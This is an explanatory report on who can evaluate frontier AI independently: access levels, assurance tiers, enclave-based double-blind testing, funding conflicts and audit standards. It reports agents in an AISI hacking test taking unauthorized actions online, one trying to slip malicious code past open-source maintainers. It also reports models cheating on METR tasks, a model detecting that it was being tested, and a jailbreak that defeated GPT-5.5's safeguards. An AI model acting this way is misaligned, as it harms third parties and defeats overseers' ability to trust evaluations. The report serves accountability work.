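More organizations take part in AI evaluations than could carry one out alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studies this gap using a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. It divides power into design authority (the right to decide what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs). Access means the terms on which others provide these resources. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the system. Independence includes the freedom to choose what to test and to publish, and the practical ability to run tests, repeat them and continue testing over time.

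They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, and sorted them by who held each kind of authority:

| | Others control the infrastructure, or the project has none | The African team controls at least part of the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Others control all or part of the design | Extractive collaboration: 4 projects | Execution without design: 0 projects |
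| The African team controls the design | Dependent innovation: 5 projects | Constrained independence: 3 projects |

In one extractive collaboration, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions received credit as co-authors for collecting images, but the African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor analyzed the results. The study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, so a need for expensive hardware does not explain this. Uhura, a test of models in African languages, is an example of dependent innovation. The African research community Masakhane designed the test but relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial interfaces to run it on their models, with free credits from OpenAI.

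Only two of the twelve projects reached a high level of independence. Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda had a foundation grant to pay for computing, and SAfriSenti, a South African language project, used its institution's own hardware and some rented computing power. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

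Ten government institutes took part in three international joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented record of running a model in any of the three, and since Canada is a rich country, national income does not fully explain which institutes ran them. Kenya's role grew from annotating and analyzing answers in Kiswahili in the second test to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing in the third. But a lead institute ran those tasks, and Kenya did not set the scoring method. Automated scoring in the third test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice errors in Kiswahili had little control over it.

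The public documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles or had no alternative, and a report may leave out some of what a participant did. Still, the distinction also applies to well-funded evaluators. Adan and colleagues treat free credits from a provider as only partial control of infrastructure, because the provider can withdraw them. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access for its evaluations and cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

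### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Evaluators run dangerous tests, so their own safety practices need checking. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, AI agents took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

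In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and deceive its maintainers. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The institute discovered the incident three days after the behavior began and contained it within about an hour. It notified GitHub and worked with the platform to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

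AISI accepted part of the blame. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. That had been common practice, but AISI said it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and it had set up some tasks incorrectly, so that they appeared impossible to complete within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even on tasks that were set up properly. The institute has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and extra checks on its tasks. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it might have missed.

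This is more candid than many system cards, but it is still an organization's account of its own failure. AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and the two were still working out the scope when AISI published the report. METR has the expertise, but the choice also reflects how small the field is, since evaluators may have to review organizations they work alongside.

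When several developers rely on one evaluator, a fault in its test setup can affect all of them. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from the evaluator Irregular, describes a review that found a few interactions involving Irregular's own test environment. According to a blog post quoted by Johnson in CyberScoop, Irregular had also reported related incidents at other labs, all from the same environment.

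## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Even a well-staffed, well-funded evaluator can check only the claims its access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the best-known case that outsiders were seeing too little. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. The paper argued for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model itself, including its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. "Outside-the-box" access covers how the company built and tested the model, including its training data, code and internal test results.

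The argument against relying on black-box tests starts from the number of possible inputs, which is far too large to search. Auditors have to guess which inputs might cause trouble, and can miss rare failures such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior. A black-box test can prove that a failure exists, but no finite number of tests can prove that there are no others. Auditors also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

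Suppose an auditor suspects that a model adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers across many conversations. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a simple classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If it cannot, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and this result is stronger evidence against the suspicion than even-handed answers would be. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect, and the classifier might fail because it is a poor one.

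*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves in practice. That position is compatible with asking for more access. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

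### From the public product to the company's files

Here are examples of safety claims that an evaluator could and could not test with each kind of access.

| Access | Can test | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The chatbot refuses to help plan an attack | The model would be unable to help if it tried |
| API (a connection for the evaluator's own software) | Known tricks for getting around the safeguards work less than 1% of the time | The model itself refuses, without help from a filter |
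| Raw reasoning text | The model earned its test score without cheating | The model wrote down everything that influenced its answer |
| Version without safeguards | The model cannot carry out a particular cyberattack | The safeguards on the released product work |
| White-box access | Training removed dangerous knowledge instead of hiding it | Staff tested the model before using it internally |
| Documents and staff | The company followed its own release procedure | There was no secret training run |

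The public product and the API both give black-box access, but the API lets evaluators automate thousands of queries and measure how often a safeguard fails. The developer may limit queries so tightly that the results have little statistical value, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators who have to wait for the release can find a dangerous capability only after the public has it.

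OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered correctly, so it did not appear to be underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples, the raw reasoning text it wrote while working toward an answer showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. Someone who saw only the answers would have missed those signs and found the result more reassuring than it was.

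Close reading can also lower a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

The safeguard-free version used for capability tests may be a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or the ordinary model with its filters switched off. To test the safeguards, evaluators need the version the public will get. AISI's experts found a single method of attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

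Some developers offer partial, or grey-box, access to a model's internals. They may show the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or let evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can be enough to restore abilities that safety training seemed to have removed. Full, or white-box, access also lets evaluators calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail. The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them.

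Developers may share very few of the documents that evaluators need to check claims about company practice. When METR evaluated one OpenAI model, for example, it had to take on trust a statement that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Anthropic gave the US government's CAISI detailed documents on known vulnerabilities and safety mechanisms, according to teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. A few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access similar to an employee's.

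Another reason Apollo gives for testing models earlier in development is that a tendency to scheme could appear partway through training and no longer be visible by the end. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* summarizes Apollo's proposal for outside assessments of whole training runs, which would cover the intermediate versions, the training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has tried assessing intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training. It first taught each version what its grader and its developer wanted. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer 40% of the time and a late one 87%, a change that testing only one version would have missed.

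### How a short test misses a real capability

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for a week or less. A short test of a model with its safeguards on can easily produce a false negative, a finding that the model lacks a capability it has.

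Suppose a model without safeguards completes a certain cyberattack in 10% of attempts. With its safeguards on, it refuses 80% of the time, so it succeeds in 2% of attempts. An evaluator has time for 30 attempts and can test only the version with safeguards. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, in which case the evaluator may report that the model cannot carry out the attack.

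| Chance of seeing no success | 30 attempts (5 days) | 120 attempts (20 days) |
|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | 55% | 9% |
| Without safeguards | 4% | Less than 0.001% |

In this example, removing the safeguards helps more than quadrupling the time does. The mistake matters because an attacker who got around the safeguards would need only ten attempts on average.

A careful evaluator would notice that the model refused about 24 of the 30 requests and report that the test included only six real attempts. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose how many samples were affected by refusals. But safeguards can also make a model give a vague or incomplete answer, which evaluators can easily mistake for a lack of skill.

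The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If the model keeps failing for the same reason, such as poor tools, repeating the test will not help much, and the evaluator needs time to build better tools. A bigger computing budget for each attempt can also help. On AISI's simulated networks for testing hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

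### How much confidence an audit can support

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to give the word "appropriate" a more definite meaning:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

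They believe these match the Code's three standards, which are "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code does not specify what access each standard requires.

Brundage and colleagues start from how confident people want to be in the result, and cover the whole company. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) range from a limited check of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company were trying to cheat.

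| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, reasoning text, filters that can be switched off, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take more sophisticated testing to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
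| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
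| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

In the earlier example, a developer runs ten tests and publishes only the seven reassuring ones. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's word about which tests it ran. At AAL-2, the auditor reads internal records and repeats a sample of the company's tests, so has a real chance of discovering the three unpublished tests. Only the two highest levels are designed to deal with a company that falsifies or hides its records.

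A correct favorable finding can also mislead. An audit of the flagship product does not cover an internal model with broader permissions, and a finding can go out of date when the developer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and to withdraw them automatically when those conditions change.

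They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money does not look like the main obstacle for developers, since a $1 million audit would cost at most about 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that California and New York count as large.

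### What researcher access programs provide

Most academics have much less access than AAL-1 involves. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits for research on topics such as alignment, misuse and the effects of AI on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be currently affiliated with an academic institution or other research organization, or work for a nonprofit that does research. They must also live in a country where the API is available. OpenAI considers applications four times a year and checks whether each proposal fits its own research priorities.

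The credits expire after a year and cover only publicly available models. OpenAI still holds participants to its usage policies, and if it suspends a safety researcher's account, the researcher has to appeal through the help center. The grant is also small for testing agents. At a round price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt with AISI's largest budget would cost $500, so the grant would cover two attempts.

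Anthropic has a similar External Researcher Access Program, which offers free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment. As of May 2025, it did not provide access to nonpublic or experimental models. Neither program gives researchers much more access than a paying customer has, and critics say such programs are no substitute for legal protection.

Developers are more generous to scientists who want to use their models than to those who want to check them. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its most advanced models through 2027 for 100,000 academics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The program is for scientific and mathematical research, and each academic can invite four collaborators. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project, 50 times OpenAI's maximum for safety research.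 But Anthropic's Claude Fable models block professional queries about biology and drug development because of the potential for misuse, so researchers in biology and chemistry have to use its Opus models instead. The same safeguard would block an academic who wanted to measure how dangerous Fable's knowledge of biology is, as in the example of the false negative.

In July 2026 Google was opening its models and agents to more "trusted researchers", governments and biosecurity organizations, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. A company that picks its testers can give them more access than it would give the public, but it is unlikely to choose a critic first.

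### Developers' reasons and the replies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by several frontier developers, makes the companies' case for limiting access in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recommends that developers give outside assessors only the information they need and protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can keep sensitive information secure before they receive it. The forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat those safeguards.

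These risks are real. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its design, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator that works for several companies might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, though the forum does not list customer privacy among its reasons. Export controls may also prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

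Casper and colleagues reply that an evaluator can analyze a model's internals without taking a copy. The evaluator could develop its analyses on a mock version of the model, and the developer could then run them on the real one, keeping the weights on its own servers. But some combinations of internal numbers would let someone reconstruct the weights, so the two sides would need a way to settle disputes over which requests to allow.

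Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. In company mergers, "clean teams" already examine confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. They are less sure that, without new laws, developers could enforce confidentiality as firmly on auditors as on their own staff.

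Technical protection does not help when the developer's real worry is what the evaluator might find. For that case, Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, much as the investors in Lyon and Maxwell's model value a company less if it stays silent.

### How evaluators hide their questions

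An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's API gives the developer every question in readable form. If the questions later end up in training data, even by accident, the model may do well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust them. A leaked safety test could teach a model to refuse the exact requests in the test while still answering similar ones.

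Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers are very reluctant to hand over the weights. In the summer of 2026, Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage leads, tried a method that kept the questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from AVERI. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. The method has five steps:

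1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a cloud provider's machines. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers over it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of the software it agreed to, and goes no further if the two differ.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
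4. Each side reviews the other's code, which runs only if both approve. Either side can black out trade secrets, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side the two had agreed on, then shuts down.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model, with questions from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI had used only public material.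 OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes the software that coordinated both trials.

The 2026 pilot did not fully match its design. Google's model relied on some proprietary functions that would have been too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all the code. Google's own services also checked the enclave's fingerprint, and outsiders could not independently rebuild part of the operating system. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but keeping its questions hidden from Google still required some trust in Google.

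Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. The test fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models would need many enclaves working together. The pilot protected the questions but did not give AVERI a deeper view of the model, which returned answers much as it would have through an API. According to MINT Research, AVERI graded those answers itself and gave Google a confidential report. Neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score for the model.

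## Who pays evaluators and who controls their reports

Even an evaluator with good access may soften an unwelcome finding or be unable to publish it, depending largely on its relationship with the developer. The developer may pay the evaluator, supply its computing power, read its report before publication and decide whether to invite it back.

### How a developer can influence a finding without asking

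A fee can influence an auditor even when the contract says payment does not depend on the result, because the auditor usually wants to work for the client again. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million per audit, and a critical report would lower its chance of winning each of the next four audits from 90% to 50%. The report would then cost the auditor 4 × 0.4 × $1 million = $1.6 million in expected revenue.

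Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and that agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

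An evaluator that refuses fees may still accept free computing power or model access, which the developer can withdraw. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. This pressure can bias an evaluator's work without producing a false statement, for example by leading the evaluator to choose a less provocative test or give the developer the benefit of the doubt on a close call.

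Shares create a more direct conflict, since an evaluator who owns part of a developer loses money if a finding lowers its value. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some evaluators may come from AI companies and be unable to sell their shares for some time. An evaluator with shares in a competitor would have a reason to be too harsh. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. An evaluator hoping for a job offer has a reason not to annoy the company, and one who has just left a company may trust former colleagues too readily.

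A developer that reviews a report before publication can correct mistakes and remove real secrets, but it can also dispute every critical sentence. An evaluator who expects such a dispute may write a milder draft.

These effects are hard to measure in AI because nobody knows what the same evaluator would have written under different terms. Economists made that comparison for pollution audits in India.

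### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, the state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. This gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements.

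Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the plants under a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
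- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old system and found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The problem was especially clear for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the particulate limit, but standard audits reported violations at only 7%.

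Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system. Standard audits had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system raised auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, at least half of that gap. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

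The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because plants in the new system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the parts reinforced one another. With higher pay alone, an auditor could still have accepted a bribe. Backchecks alone would have deterred auditors only weakly as long as plants could reward lenient ones with more work. The extra money does not seem to explain the honesty, since doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

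In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### What carries over to AI

The result most relevant to AI is that the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed. This suggests that choosing reputable evaluators is not enough, and neither are rules against false reports, which Gujarat already had.

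AI evaluation could plausibly use backchecks also, with a second evaluator repeating a random sample of the first one's tests, as long as the developer kept the same version of the model available. This would catch invented or careless results, but not an evaluator who chose easy tests and reported the results accurately, which is probably the more realistic worry.

Random assignment would be harder because Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all take the same measurements, while AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialties. A lottery might send a biology team to test hacking ability. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be difficult, because it requires a trusted reading to compare with the auditor's. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, even though they could measure the same smokestack and get similar numbers.

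The experiment also took place under a regulator that required the audits, set numerical limits and could shut a plant down. Without those powers, more honest reports might not have reduced pollution. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that client-paid auditing can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence about evaluators who take no fee and depend on the developer for access.

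### Where AI evaluators get their money

The ICML 2026 paper *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces who funded the outside evaluations in the 75 system cards it studied. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurs, and the disclosed funding is significantly more concentrated than expected by chance. Some developers fund organizations that help evaluate their models. The concentration may reflect a small field with few interested donors, so it is not itself evidence of bias. But if one large funder withdrew or changed its priorities, several evaluators could suffer at once.

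According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors with money, subsidized use of its models or both, though some decline. The company says that payment never depends on the results, which rules out the most direct form of influence, but the hope of another contract could still influence assessors.

METR refuses payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some AI lab staff. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account but doesn't weaken them. Gyges (2026),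 in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who dealt with Anthropic had to meet the legal independence standards for financial auditors.

Transluce is taking no payment for a six-week assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests that was due to start in early December 2026. OpenAI is covering the computing costs, providing devices and workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. FAR.AI accepts paid consulting work from developers, and promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work and which research the work has informed.

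Selling other services to a developer can create a conflict of interest even when the evaluation is free. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, says that evaluators working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with it. This condition could matter for Apollo Research, which published its own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and also promotes a product, Watcher. Whether that creates a conflict depends on who Watcher's customers are.

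Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators can meet the financial part by refusing the company's money. The operational part is harder, because evaluators who specialize in unreleased models need developers to keep giving them access.

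### Approval before publication

OpenAI says it reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy. The contract excerpts it published in November 2025 define confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs and any work the assessor produces by using them. An assessor who finds a flaw in an unreleased model may therefore need OpenAI's written approval to publish it. The agreement's terms are also confidential, which could stop an assessor from explaining why a report is incomplete.

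Another excerpt is less restrictive. It lets researchers publish noncommercial work on publicly available versions of the model without approval, and ends the confidentiality of most other information after two years. Two years would be too late for many safety findings, since the company might have replaced the model by then.

METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published detailed reports after OpenAI reviewed them, so the review process does not prevent serious work from appearing. But readers cannot compare a published report with its first draft, and they do not know whether other reports went unpublished. Outsiders face the same difficulty with a developer's own unpublished tests.

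Evaluators can refuse restrictive terms. FAR.AI keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competition. A large evaluator with other income can more easily afford to turn down a contract. Newer agreements for work inside developers have their own publication terms. For example, Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions.

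### The FrontierMath dispute

Funding can undermine confidence in a test even without evidence of cheating, as a January 2025 dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark showed. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, released the benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch publicly acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that announcement.

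Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. After a contractor complained online in January, Tamay Besiroglu, a senior member of Epoch, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them and that Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems to check the results. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

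In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one in the announcement and Epoch used a different test setup, so the result does not show that OpenAI trained on the questions. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a safety test would raise the same doubts if the model's developer secretly paid for it and could read the answers.

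Epoch AI now promises to disclose any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, according to its *Support us* page. It still does paid work for companies, aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and puts any profit into its mission. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it studies, although diversification reduces its interest in any single company.

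### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluation, published in December 2025 with a checklist. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so evaluators wrote the standard they apply to their own work. Because AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation, an organization could meet it this year and lose its access next year.

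In the harshest public critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman goes through the standard's conflict-of-interest rules and argues that they miss several of the most common conflicts. The table lists the main conditions, drawing on his quotations and on summaries by Adan and colleagues and by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Subject | Condition | What it leaves open |
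|---|---|---|
| Access | Open-ended queries at minimum, ideally access to the model's internals | Whether the developer will grant access again |
| Resources | Enough time, and enough computing power for exploratory tests | Dependence on a developer's free credits |
| Analytic autonomy | The evaluator controls the scope, methods and presentation of results | Caution about upsetting the developer |
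| Methods | The evaluator is open about how it did the work | Tests it decided not to run |
| Control (§2.2) | The developer does not control the evaluator organizationally or financially | Control by a competitor |
| Conflicts (§2.4) | The evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Which conflicts count as relevant |
| Ownership (§2.4(3)) | The evaluator discloses equity stakes, including a competitor's | Donors who own shares in AI companies |
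| Employment (§2.4(5)) | The evaluator states whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers |
| Personal shares | People step aside if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the company | Ties to friends and former colleagues |

Bak-Coleman gives examples of employment ties that the checklist missed. One person who worked on a METR assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman links to its disclosures. Another researcher had recently left OpenAI before working on a METR report that evaluated the company, and that report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks its contributors about competing interests from the previous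 48 months.

The gap on competitors may also have a real case in Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Two US heart associations that write medical guidelines have a stricter rule. Panelists with ties to a maker of competing products can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

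The general duty in §2.4 covers many of Bak-Coleman's examples, since a pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict of interest. His criticism still has merit, because an evaluator filling in a checklist is less likely to report something when no question covers it. Adding questions about recent jobs, offers and donors' shares would take little effort. Barring everyone with a recent tie would be harder for a field that recruits many of its experts from the companies it evaluates.

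No checklist can remove the pressure on evaluators who hope for future access. A developer can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason, and the evaluator may be unable to prove that a critical report was the cause.

### Donors have views too

Donations allow an evaluator to refuse developers' money, but critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). This movement tries to use evidence to do the most good, and many of its supporters think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members belong to a network that grew with the movement's funding, in which the same people keep appearing as board members and advisers.

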